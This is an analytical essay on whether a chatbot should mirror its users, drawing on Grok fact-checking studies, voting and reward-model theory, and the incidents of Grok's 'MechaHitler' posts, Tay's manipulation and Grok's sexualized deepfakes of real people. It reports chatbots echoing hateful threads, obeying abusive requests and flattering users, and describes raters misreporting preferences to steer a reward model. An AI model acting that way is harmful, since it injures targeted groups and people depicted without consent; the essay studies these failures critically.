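These motives complicate the evidence but do not reverse it. Grok's verdict is useful in an argument only if other people think it reflects more than the opinion of whoever asked, or of whichever side has more users, so a person who wants support also benefits from the chatbot's reputation for accuracy. But these requests come from people who chose to consult Grok, and many other requests are for opinions or jokes, so the evidence does not show that users in general prefer accuracy to agreement on every subject.

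Grok's accuracy depends on the standard used to judge it. In the latest version of the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. With so few posts, the difference is too small to mean much. An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, found a larger gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% between fact-checkers. It also found that the versions of Grok available to programmers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called a post true and the other false.

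Grok does worse when news is breaking and reliable reports are scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an analysis of about 130,000 posts, found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of that war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in a later conflict Grok sometimes failed to recognize manipulated images, but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Users' posts are the most plentiful source at such moments, which makes mirroring them especially tempting, but it would also be least reliable then because the posts are among the least independent sources.

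Wack and Warren found a displayed Community Note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Every displayed note flags a post as misleading, so these figures imply that Grok and the note agreed on about four fifths of the posts where both gave a clear verdict. Some of the other notes didn't contradict Grok, since 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts it judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an earlier comparison, in which Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading.

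Agreement between two checkers is more convincing if neither has copied the other. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first request to Grok, so Grok can rarely have taken its verdict from a displayed note. But 45.5% of the posts with any note, displayed or not, had one written before the first request, and the protest footage shows that Grok can use a proposed note. The comparison also covers only posts on which opposing raters agreed, where the facts were probably clearer than usual.

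Community Notes is a poor guide to accuracy by itself because X's rules prevent it from displaying notes that say a post is not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Readers therefore can't tell from the absence of a note whether a post is true, nobody has checked it, or the raters disagreed. Grok is useful here because it can confirm a true post that many users doubt, which it could not do if it mirrored those users. It is also faster, usually answering within about a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

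### Three kinds of question

How strong the majority view is as evidence depends on the kind of question. The date of the protest footage is now known, but suppose a developer had earlier asked a balanced panel of 26 people whether it was from 2017 or 2025. In Allen and colleagues' study, groups of that size correctly classified 82.6% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. If this panel were equally reliable, and both dates had seemed equally likely at first, a majority for 2017 would raise the probability of that date from 50% to about 83%. A chatbot with no better evidence should then use the majority view.

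Then somebody discovers that the footage did not exist online before October 2025. This is much stronger evidence than the vote of a panel that had not checked, so the chatbot should answer 2025 even if all 26 people said 2017. A mirroring chatbot would have to keep saying 2017 until the majority changed its mind. Condorcet's theorem can therefore justify consulting users on a factual question, but not repeating their answer once better evidence is available.

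Economists disagree about how much, if at all, immigration lowers the wages of low-paid workers. Suppose 70% of a platform's users believe it lowers them a lot. Some users will have relevant experience, but they can't tell from their own workplace what wages would have been with fewer immigrants, and many will have heard about the research from the same few posts. There is no good reason to think each user is more likely than not to be right. Even a majority of economists would be weaker evidence than its size suggests, since many of them study the same data.

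Allen and colleagues' results also give reason for caution. Shown one true article and one that was not, a large enough group rated the true one higher about 90 to 92% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74 to 78% of the time if they had not. Part of that drop occurs because the fact-checkers' verdict is itself more likely to be wrong when they disagree. But if experts cannot settle a question, a developer has no way to check whether the crowd has answered it correctly.

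An accurate answer about wages would give the range of estimates, explain why they differ and say how uncertain they are. If someone asks what people on X think, the chatbot can report what 70% of users believe, but their belief adds almost nothing to what is known about wages. A chatbot that gave the majority answer would present an open question as settled, which would misrepresent the evidence even if the majority later turned out to be right.

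Some questions of value look like questions of fact. In the exchange that Migliarini and colleagues collected about Nigeria's presidential candidates, the user wanted a choice based on "strictly Competence, Capacity, and Credibility", and Grok chose Peter Obi, citing his cleaner record. Records can show whether a candidate has faced charges or balanced a budget, but how much a clean record should count against long experience is a question of value.

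Condorcet's theorem cannot help with that choice, because p is the probability of picking the correct answer and there may not be one. Some philosophers believe that questions of value do have correct answers. If they are right, p exists, but developers have no agreed test for whether it is above or below one half. If p is below one half, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

It is therefore unclear what it would mean for the verdict itself to be accurate, although the claims around it can still be checked for accuracy. A survey could establish that most Nigerian users of X prefer Obi, but that wouldn't make it accurate to say that he is the best choice. Mirroring the verdict therefore can't be defended or criticized on grounds of accuracy, and a defender has to show instead that giving everyone the majority's verdict is fair to users outside the majority.

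## Whether averaging represents users fairly

The second premise of the argument for mirroring is that users' views have a better claim to be expressed than the developer's. It appeals because developers hold a lot of power, are few, and cannot be voted out by users. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) compare this power with that of social media platforms, which presented themselves as neutral while their moderation and ranking rules favoured some content. They describe AI companies as exercising a "private, unaccountable sovereignty".

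A chatbot's answers affect its users, who read them, quote them in arguments and sometimes act on them. A defender of averaging can add that, where evidence cannot settle a question, counting every user's view once treats users as equals. This argument is about fair procedure, so it doesn't depend on the majority being right, and the limits of Condorcet's theorem don't count against it.

### Users, members and voters

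A platform's users are not the public. An immigration law also applies to people who have never used X, above all those who want to enter the country. A defender of mirroring can reply that a chatbot talks to its users, and that nobody expects a club's newsletter to poll non-members. That reply is good when the subject is the platform's own jokes and manners, but weaker when the chatbot takes a position on how the law should treat people who don't use the platform.

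Joining a platform is also different from voting. People open an account to follow football or keep up with friends, and this doesn't authorize anyone to announce an opinion on immigration in their name. A defender of averaging can reply that nobody authorized the developer either, and that a good survey represents people who never asked to be represented. But survey respondents know what they are being asked. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, someone who chooses between two chatbot replies can't separate what they personally enjoy from what they think serves the public. A rater may like a reply that mocks politicians without wanting the chatbot to mock politicians to everyone. To learn what raters want the chatbot to say to everyone, the developer would have to ask them directly, in a survey or a public consultation.

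When asked how a chatbot should behave, some people say it should not take sides. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how they would instruct a chatbot to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the responses by the values they mentioned and found that 18% of respondents objected to a chatbot that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make up their own minds. Only 1% asked for a chatbot that exerts influence. The survey question did not mention bias or influence, so more people might object if asked about them directly. A developer who defers to users therefore has some reason to keep the chatbot from taking anyone's side, including the majority's.

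The English philosopher John Stuart Mill raised a more general objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that prevailing opinion can oppress dissenters as much as a government can, and that a society has no right to silence them even when they are very few. Their opinion may be wholly or partly true, and people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice. A defender of mirroring can reply that it silences nobody, since users in the minority can go on posting, and that Mill's argument counts equally against a developer who gives its own opinion to everyone. Both replies are correct, but the second does not support mirroring the average user. If neither the developer's opinion nor the majority's should dominate, the natural conclusion is that the chatbot should present several opinions.

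Majority rule is easiest to justify when a group has to make a single decision. A country can have only one immigration law at a time, so some people must lose, but a vote at least counts their preferences. A chatbot writes each reply separately, so it doesn't have to choose one answer for everyone. A common answer still has some value, because outsiders can check it and users in a public thread can discuss it. But a common answer that lays out the main positions would provide these benefits just as well as one that gives the majority's view.

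The premise holds in a limited form, in that users have a better claim than a developer acting alone to influence a chatbot's tone, its defaults and the order of its arguments. An average would honour that claim only if it served users well and treated them fairly, and it can fail to do so in at least three ways.

### Strength of feeling

Suppose users rate how satisfied they would be, from 0 to 1, with two replies to a question about immigration. Reply A includes a joke about immigrants and reply B does not. A 60% majority of users mildly prefer the joke, rating A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% find it insulting and rate A at 0 and B at 1. In a vote, A wins by 60 to 40. But A's average rating is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

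| What the chatbot does | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone A, the majority answer | 0.36 |
| Matches the distribution, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% | about 0.50 |
| Gives everyone B | 0.70 |
| Gives each user the reply that user prefers | 0.76 |

Both forms of mirroring do worse than giving everyone the reply that loses the vote. The vote records that 60% of users prefer A, but not that those users would hardly notice the difference.

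In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how large such losses can become when a developer learns from comparisons. For each possible population, they divide the highest average satisfaction that any option could achieve by the average satisfaction that a learning method achieves with unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 1 means that the method loses no average satisfaction in any population.

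In their model, each user has a satisfaction u between 0 and 1 for every option, and the developer sees only which of two options a user chose. Users choose with some randomness, following the formula that reward models use for raters' choices, with β(u(x) − u(y)) in place of the difference between the two scores. β sets how reliably choices follow satisfaction (a different quantity from the β that set the penalty in post-training). With β at 5, users pick the option they prefer 62% of the time if their satisfaction with the two options differs by 0.1, and 99% of the time if it differs by 1.

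Their theorem holds for any β above 0. If each user makes one comparison and there are many options, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If each user makes two or more comparisons, the same limit applies to every rule that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of options. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to each of the others head to head. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. It rises because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. When people always pick the option they prefer, a mild preference leads to the same choices as an intense one.

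This makes the model more favorable to minorities than an ordinary vote. In the joke example, users who mildly prefer A often pick B by chance, while insulted users almost never pick A. When β is 5, A wins only about 38% of comparisons, so B, the better reply, comes out ahead. A wins most comparisons only if β is above roughly 16.

Randomness does not always help the minority, however, as the proof of the theorem shows. Suppose β is still 5, and 19.9% of users rate one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80.1% rate the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Users' choices then split evenly between any two options. Yet the special option's average rating is 0.199, about two and a half times the 0.080 average for each of the others. If each user makes only one comparison, the results look like coin tosses, and the developer cannot tell which option is special,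 even after collecting more comparisons of this kind.

The usual form of post-training, which uses a reward model, can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can be about twice as high when β is large, even if the model may depart freely from its original behaviour. If that departure is bounded, the distortion can grow exponentially with β when raters mostly compare answers unlike those the model tends to write. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, and its worst case exactly matches the limit. These are worst-case results, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much satisfaction a real platform's users would lose.

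A defender can also deny that average satisfaction is the right measure. One person's rating of 0.6 may not mean the same as another's, and people who know that their ratings will count can exaggerate them. Giving each person one vote avoids both problems, but the defender can then claim only that the majority answer counts users equally, not that it serves them well overall. Equal votes offer little to people who are outvoted on most subjects.

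### Differences the reward model never sees

A reward model learns from the choices of many raters, and its training data usually doesn't record which rater made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data "hidden context". They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from the voting rule of the same name. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another of the available answers.

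Suppose that raters compare three answers about immigration: admit fewer people, admit the same number, or admit more. Sixty percent of them rank the answers in that order. The other 40% rank the same number first, then more, then fewer. Each row of the table gives the share of raters who prefer one answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Preferred to "fewer" | Preferred to "the same" | Preferred to "more" | Borda count |
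|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Admit the same number | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Admit more | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores admitting the same number highest, although 60% of raters ranked "fewer" first and "fewer" beats each of the other two answers head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a known weakness of Borda counting, which developers adopt without deciding to.

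Admitting the same number may well be the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But it is not the majority answer, so a developer who trained a reward model on users' choices to make the chatbot give the majority answer would fail. The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. If raters never see "admit more", which everyone likes less than "the same", then "fewer" wins by 60 to 40 and becomes the chatbot's favoured opinion, even though no rater has changed their mind.

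Raters can exploit this too. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer "more" to "the same", the Borda count of "the same" falls from 70% to 40%, and "fewer" wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the standard method gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A developer who announced that users' ratings would set the chatbot's opinions should expect users to try misreporting on a platform where people already organize campaigns.

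With only two answers, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so when users differ in ways the reward model can't detect, the result ignores how strongly each user prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American universities. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other material, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the answers slightly more useful to most students and much less useful to those who need the money. The company could have avoided the harm if the reward model had been given each student's income, or if the chatbot had asked students about it.

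The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Real reward models have to estimate scores for answers that nobody has compared. Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, whereas a chatbot can write countless variations on an answer. The Borda result is therefore best read as a description of the training target, which a particular product may miss.

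Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this method on data that mixed choices from raters asked to prefer helpful answers with choices from raters asked to prefer harmless ones, and it detected the conflict. A developer could use the method to find the questions that divide a platform's users, but would still have to decide how the chatbot should handle them.

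### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority answers to separate questions may also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the users form three equal groups, and all of them agree that the country should admit fewer immigrants if, and only if, two things are true: immigration lowers the pay of low-paid workers, and protecting their pay matters more than the benefits of immigration.

| | Does it lower their pay? | Does protecting their pay matter more? | Should the country admit fewer? |
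|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent with one another, even though each group's own answers are consistent. A chatbot that gave the majority answer to every question would accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

Matching the distribution would not solve this, because the chatbot's three answers would contradict one another about 48% of the time unless it imitated a single user throughout the conversation.

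Other voting rules have similar trouble. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered every possible rule for turning the yes-or-no judgements of two or more people into judgements of the group. The judgements must cover at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee group judgements that are complete (taking a side on every proposition), consistent and deductively closed (accepting whatever follows from them) while also meeting three conditions:

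- it works for every combination of individual judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed;
- it gives the same result if people swap judgements with one another, so nobody has special weight;
- it treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

The developer must give up either the majority's conclusion or one of its premises. If the majority decides only the premises and the chatbot reasons from them, it will recommend admitting fewer immigrants, which two thirds of users oppose. The developer could instead keep the majority's conclusion and drop a premise, but the votes provide no reason to drop one rather than the other.

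List and Pettit give an example in which reasoning from the premises goes even further wrong. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different claim, so two of the three accept each claim, but all three oppose the purchase. A chatbot that reasoned from the majority view on each claim would recommend it.

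A developer can also have the chatbot take sides only when users broadly agree. With three questions, requiring more than two thirds of users to support an answer prevents contradictions. But no answer in the immigration example has that much support, so the chatbot would not take a side on any of the questions.

The defender's average user does exist in one situation. Suppose an odd number of users can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, all of its supporters stand on one side and all of its opponents on the other. List and Pettit explain that the majority answers are then exactly the views of the person in the middle, so they are consistent and a real user holds them. A platform whose users take most of their opinions from two political parties might come close to this. The pattern fails when people reach the same verdict for different reasons, as groups 2 and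 3 do, and that seems common on immigration.

### What happens to minority preferences

The PRISM responses show how much people disagree about what they want from a chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no more than about 23% asked for any other value. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted claims that others consider unacceptable to say. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Another 11% mentioned restrictions on what it may say, and of those, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

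Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude from this that current training lets the majority's preferences override those of minorities. A single reward model would presumably favour a human-sounding chatbot with restrictions, and people who asked for the opposite on both points would get neither. They also note that many requests were conditional. Some people, for example, wanted the chatbot to avoid abusive language unless a user asked for it. A suitable default that users can change could satisfy most people on both sides of such a dispute, but people can't express that preference by choosing between two replies.

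The conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't demonstrate it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not train a reward model, so they could not observe what one would learn. The responses averaged only 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind, so people may care about values they didn't mention. The sorting was also partly subjective. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the responses agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49).

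Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models on PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot replies. They started with a general-purpose reward model, which favoured the same reply as participants from seven countries in an average of 58.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The figure ranged from 51.6% for Mexico to 64.1% for South Africa. Further training on each country's own ratings raised the average to 62.1% and Mexico's figure to 60.9%, but lowered South Africa's to 61.8%. The best version of the researchers' own method, which focuses on ratings that depart from the general model but gives less weight to extreme departures, reached an average of 63.4%.

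This fits the claim that a general reward model overlooks some groups. It doesn't show that the model serves a majority better, because Oh and colleagues left out participants from the United States and Britain, whom they regard as the majority in the data. Adjusting the reward model to one country brought only modest gains, and the adjusted model still disagreed with that country's participants on more than a third of pairs. Some of this disagreement probably comes from inconsistent ratings, but some must come from differences among people in the same country, which a national average hides just as a global one does.

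### A different answer for each user

If no single answer suits everyone, the developer could adapt the chatbot to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences serves a hypothetical average user who matches no real person well. Someone who differs from the majority on formality, length and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for them in all three respects. Personalization, she argues, would help such people without making anyone else worse off. As evidence she cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. LaMP tests whether adapting to a user improves performance, not whether it is good for users to hear their own opinions.

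The arithmetic supports her view. In the joke example, giving each user the reply they preferred raised average satisfaction to 0.76, more than any single reply for everyone could achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker case, in which two equally large groups want different answers and each gets no satisfaction from the other's. Giving everyone either answer, or any mix of the two, yields an average satisfaction of 0.5, while giving each group the answer it wants yields 1.

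They also developed a training method for groups that overlap, since one person can be young, Canadian and conservative. For every group on a list chosen in advance, the method's distortion approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. It can be lower in groups whose members want the same thing, but the worst-case limit does not improve if group membership is unrelated to what people want. The amount of data the method needs rises slowly with the number of groups, but sharply if the smallest group is very small. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning gave everyone the same mix.

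Giving customers different coffees harms no one. But if a chatbot gave each group its preferred opinion on immigration, it would tell both supporters and opponents that they were right. That is sycophancy towards groups, and with enough information about each user it becomes sycophancy towards individuals, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

Gârbacea acknowledges that a personalized chatbot could isolate people in filter bubbles, where they hear mainly what they already believe, and leave them with fewer shared facts to argue about. It could also entrench their values by removing the friction that leads people to reconsider. And the more a system learns about a person's beliefs and weaknesses, the better it can manipulate them. But she argues that giving everyone the majority's preferences is also a kind of manipulation, since it pushes people towards uniformity. She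 adds that developers can limit the risks of personalization by showing users what the system has inferred about them, letting them correct it, and exposing them to opposing views.

Her first point shows that a common answer isn't neutral, but it does not make the two dangers equal. A user who disagrees with a chatbot's standard answer can at least see that it is standard and compare it with other people's objections. Someone who receives a tailored answer may not know that others got different ones.

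The safeguards are more persuasive, partly because they would prevent much of the effect personalization could otherwise have on opinions. Gârbacea considers it clearly appropriate to adapt tone, length, format and technical level, but allows adaptation on topics that involve values only with transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns. A chatbot that followed this advice on immigration could suit the length and style of its explanation to the user, but it would have to include arguments the user disliked. Its answer would describe the range of views more than it would agree with the user.

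Personalization is a good remedy for averaging in matters of style. PRISM provides some evidence that people would welcome it, since 12% of respondents asked for a chatbot that adapts to the user or the situation and about 1% objected. On contested opinions, personalization removes the unfairness of giving everyone the majority's view, but it also gives users a new reason to distrust the view they hear, because it has been tailored to them.

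Gârbacea's proposal would keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone, whatever their individual preferences. It will not always be clear what that protection covers. Users who enjoy the joke about immigrants may see it as a matter of tone, which they should be free to choose, but immigrants have an interest in it too, and many of them may not use the platform.

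## Whether typical users' standards are safe enough

The last premise also requires that mirroring users not reduce safety too much. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI blamed instructions that made it take its cue from users' posts. Most people on X presumably don't praise Hitler or torment strangers, so one might have expected a chatbot with their standards to behave better.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

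Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software behind the Grok account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions about how to treat users' posts. During the 16 hours the instructions were live, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases when nobody had asked for anything of the kind.

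xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means taking out parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and went on, "Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat what the post already said.

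xAI described the effects of these passages, and the sequence behind them is fairly easy to reconstruct. When a user tags Grok in a thread, the model receives its standing instructions together with the earlier posts. If those posts insult Jews, a reply that reflects their tone and language will probably insult Jews too. The ban on repeating the post makes a neutral summary less likely and may push the model to add something new in the same spirit. What xAI calls Grok's "core values" should have prevented such a reply, but the company found that the three passages led Grok to ignore them in some circumstances for the sake of engagement. The reply then becomes part of the thread. The next time someone tags Grok there, the model has one more hateful post to match, and this one is its own. xAI acknowledged that Grok had reinforced leanings that users introduced, "including any hate speech in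 the same X thread".

A few lines of text were enough to change the model's behavior, without new training. Wccftech quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI's account warrants some caution because the company was investigating its own product and other instructions may have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. According to a New York Times passage quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), the old instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based", a slang term that the far right uses for remarks that defy "woke" opinion. Telling a chatbot to offend people gives it an attitude the developer chose and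 doesn't require it to copy anybody. xAI named its three passages together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hatred came from matching posts and how much from instructions to offend.

Musk gave a simpler explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits the cases where users baited Grok, but not those where it made Nazi references that users hadn't asked for.

To fix the problem, xAI switched off Grok's replies, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts that xAI had already made the prompt public in May, when it blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders check the instructions a company means to use, but it helps less when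 other instructions are added by accident elsewhere in the software.

xAI made a second repair within days. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the chatbot, which has none, searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The search had retrieved posts left over from the first failure.

### A thread is not the average user

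The New York Times summed up xAI's explanation by saying that the instructions led Grok to mirror X users too closely. The users it mirrored were the ones in each thread. Nothing in the three passages told Grok to work out what the platform's users as a whole would say, and their majority answer would probably not have praised Hitler. The failure is more like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, except that Grok adapted to a conversation among several people instead of to one person. Grok's failure therefore doesn't refute the proposal to mirror the average user.

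A developer who aims to mirror the average user could easily end up mirroring the people who reply in a thread. Suppose that 10 of a platform's 1,000 users are openly hateful. Six of them each reply once to an antisemitic post, as do two of the other 990 users. Hateful users are 1% of the platform but wrote 75% of the replies, so a model trained on this thread would learn that such a post usually gets a hateful reply. To mirror the average user, the model would have to answer as all 1,000 people would if asked, but the platform has no record of how the 992 who didn't reply would have answered.

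The episode also counts against the most modest version of the proposal, in which the chatbot copies only users' tone. The passage that xAI blamed mentions tone, context and language, but not opinions. Yet xAI found that it made Grok give priority to "adhering to prior posts in the thread", whatever they contained. The same instruction would probably have produced harmless banter in a thread about football. Matching tone is safe only if something else stops the chatbot from matching a cruel tone.

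Even with a perfect measurement of all the users, a chatbot could mirror them either by giving the majority answer or by matching the distribution of their answers, and the choice matters for safety. As noted earlier, users called on Grok about a million times a day in late August 2025. Suppose that one request in 100 concerns a subject on which 1% of users would reply hatefully. A chatbot that gave the majority answer would post no hateful replies on those subjects, while one that matched the distribution would post about 100 a day, in public. The majority answer is therefore safer as long as the majority isn't itself hostile, which makes it a weak protection for a small group that most of a platform's users dislike.

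### Tay and the users who turn up

Microsoft had a similar failure nine years earlier. In March 2016, its research arm and its Bing search unit introduced an experimental chatbot called Tay (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Anyone could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging services, and according to CNNMoney (2016), it picked up new language from the people who did. In less than a day, users got it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft took it down.

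Users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in at least two ways. Some asked it to repeat their words, which involved no learning and let any one person dictate what it posted. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack" and took full responsibility, saying it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one.

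Heavy posters distort the average post in the same way, but Tay's attackers did it deliberately and within a day. A developer could avoid the problem by basing the target on an occasional survey of randomly chosen, verified users, because no group could skew the results overnight. This is one reason to mirror people rather than their messages.

Tay's failure required a coordinated attack, but Grok's in July 2025, as xAI explained it, did not. A chatbot instructed to match posts will produce hateful replies wherever people are already posting hateful things.

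### What users asked Grok to do

In late December 2025, X let users edit images, including other people's. Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* describes how users soon exploited this to make sexualized pictures of real, identifiable people, many of them women and some of them children. Grok, X's chatbot, posted the results publicly. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* reports that women were finding such pictures of themselves, requested by strangers, in the replies to their posts.

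Grok was carrying out requests here, not expressing opinions, but the episode is still relevant because a chatbot that copied its users' standards would also copy their views on which requests to refuse.

Demand for Grok deepfakes was high. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 an hour in early January 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, gave a figure of more than 6,000 an hour, but Western Standard's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* notes that he was relying on reports from the time, so his figure may not independently confirm Bloomberg's. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

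At 6,700 an hour, requests would total about 160,000 a day, roughly a sixth of the posts that called on Grok on an average day the previous August, although total use may have changed by then. The requests seem to have come from more than a handful of pranksters, though one person can send many, and none of the figures measures how many people were involved or what share of X's users they were.

Requests are also a biased measure of users' standards, because they come from people who want, for example, a sexualized picture of a stranger, and not from people who find the idea repellent. A developer who inferred the limits from requests would therefore see mostly reasons to loosen them.

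A survey would correct this, and most users would probably say that Grok should refuse. But suppose they were merely amused, and 1,000 people saw an edited photograph, including the woman in it. Satisfaction is scored from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example of the joke about immigrants. It rises by 0.01 for each of the other 999 people and falls from 1 to 0 for the woman. The gains add up to 9.99 and the loss is 1, so average satisfaction goes up. Measuring strength of feeling protected the minority in the joke example because that minority was large, but it can't protect one person from a big enough audience. And if she has no account on X, a survey of its users won't include her.

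Grok gave users the pictures they asked for and harmed the people shown in them. The main weakness in letting users' standards set the limits is that users are often tolerating harm to someone else, however well a developer measures what they will tolerate. The antisemitic replies of July also insulted Jews who had never written to Grok or opened the thread.

### What the regulators found

Requiring consent, unlike following the average user, leaves the decision to the person in the picture, however many others would enjoy the image. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, Dufresne concluded in June 2026 that the companies had broken Canadian federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards and without the consent of the people whose images it used.

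He also concluded that a reasonable person would not consider this use of personal information appropriate. The reasonable person is a legal standard that an investigator applies to the circumstances of a case, so the result doesn't change if a platform's average user enjoys the pictures.

X disagreed with the findings and said it had taken all reasonable steps. The companies agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits but refused to suspend the image generator pending proof that its safeguards worked. Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* adds that the companies did not finish assessing the tool's privacy risks until March 2026, eight months after its launch, and that the commissioner can neither fine them nor order them to comply.

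Other authorities have not ruled. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said in October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle writes that X's three annual risk reports under European law never assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

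Common Sense Media says that X and xAI blamed the images on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking". A developer that lets demand set the limits can always make this excuse, even though it built the tool and decided what the tool would refuse. Some news outlets made the excuse easier by reporting that Grok had apologized. The Present Age points out that Grok generated the apology because a user asked for it, while xAI sent Reuters an automatic message dismissing the press.

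### Mirroring inside fixed limits

A defender of mirroring can accept all of this and keep most of the proposal. The developer could rule out certain replies in advance, no matter who asks for them, and have the chatbot mirror its users only among the remaining replies. If s is the share of users who would give a particular permitted reply, and S is the share who would give any one of the permitted replies, then a chatbot that matches its users' distribution over permitted replies gives that reply with probability s/S.

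Suppose that 60% of the people in a hostile thread would answer with hatred, 25% with a joke and 15% with an objection. Without limits, the majority answer is hateful. If hateful replies are ruled out, the permitted replies make up 40% of the total and most of them are jokes. A chatbot that gave the majority answer would then always joke, while one that matched the distribution of permitted replies would joke 62.5% of the time and object 37.5% of the time. The limits change nothing on a question about which film to watch, where every likely reply is permitted.

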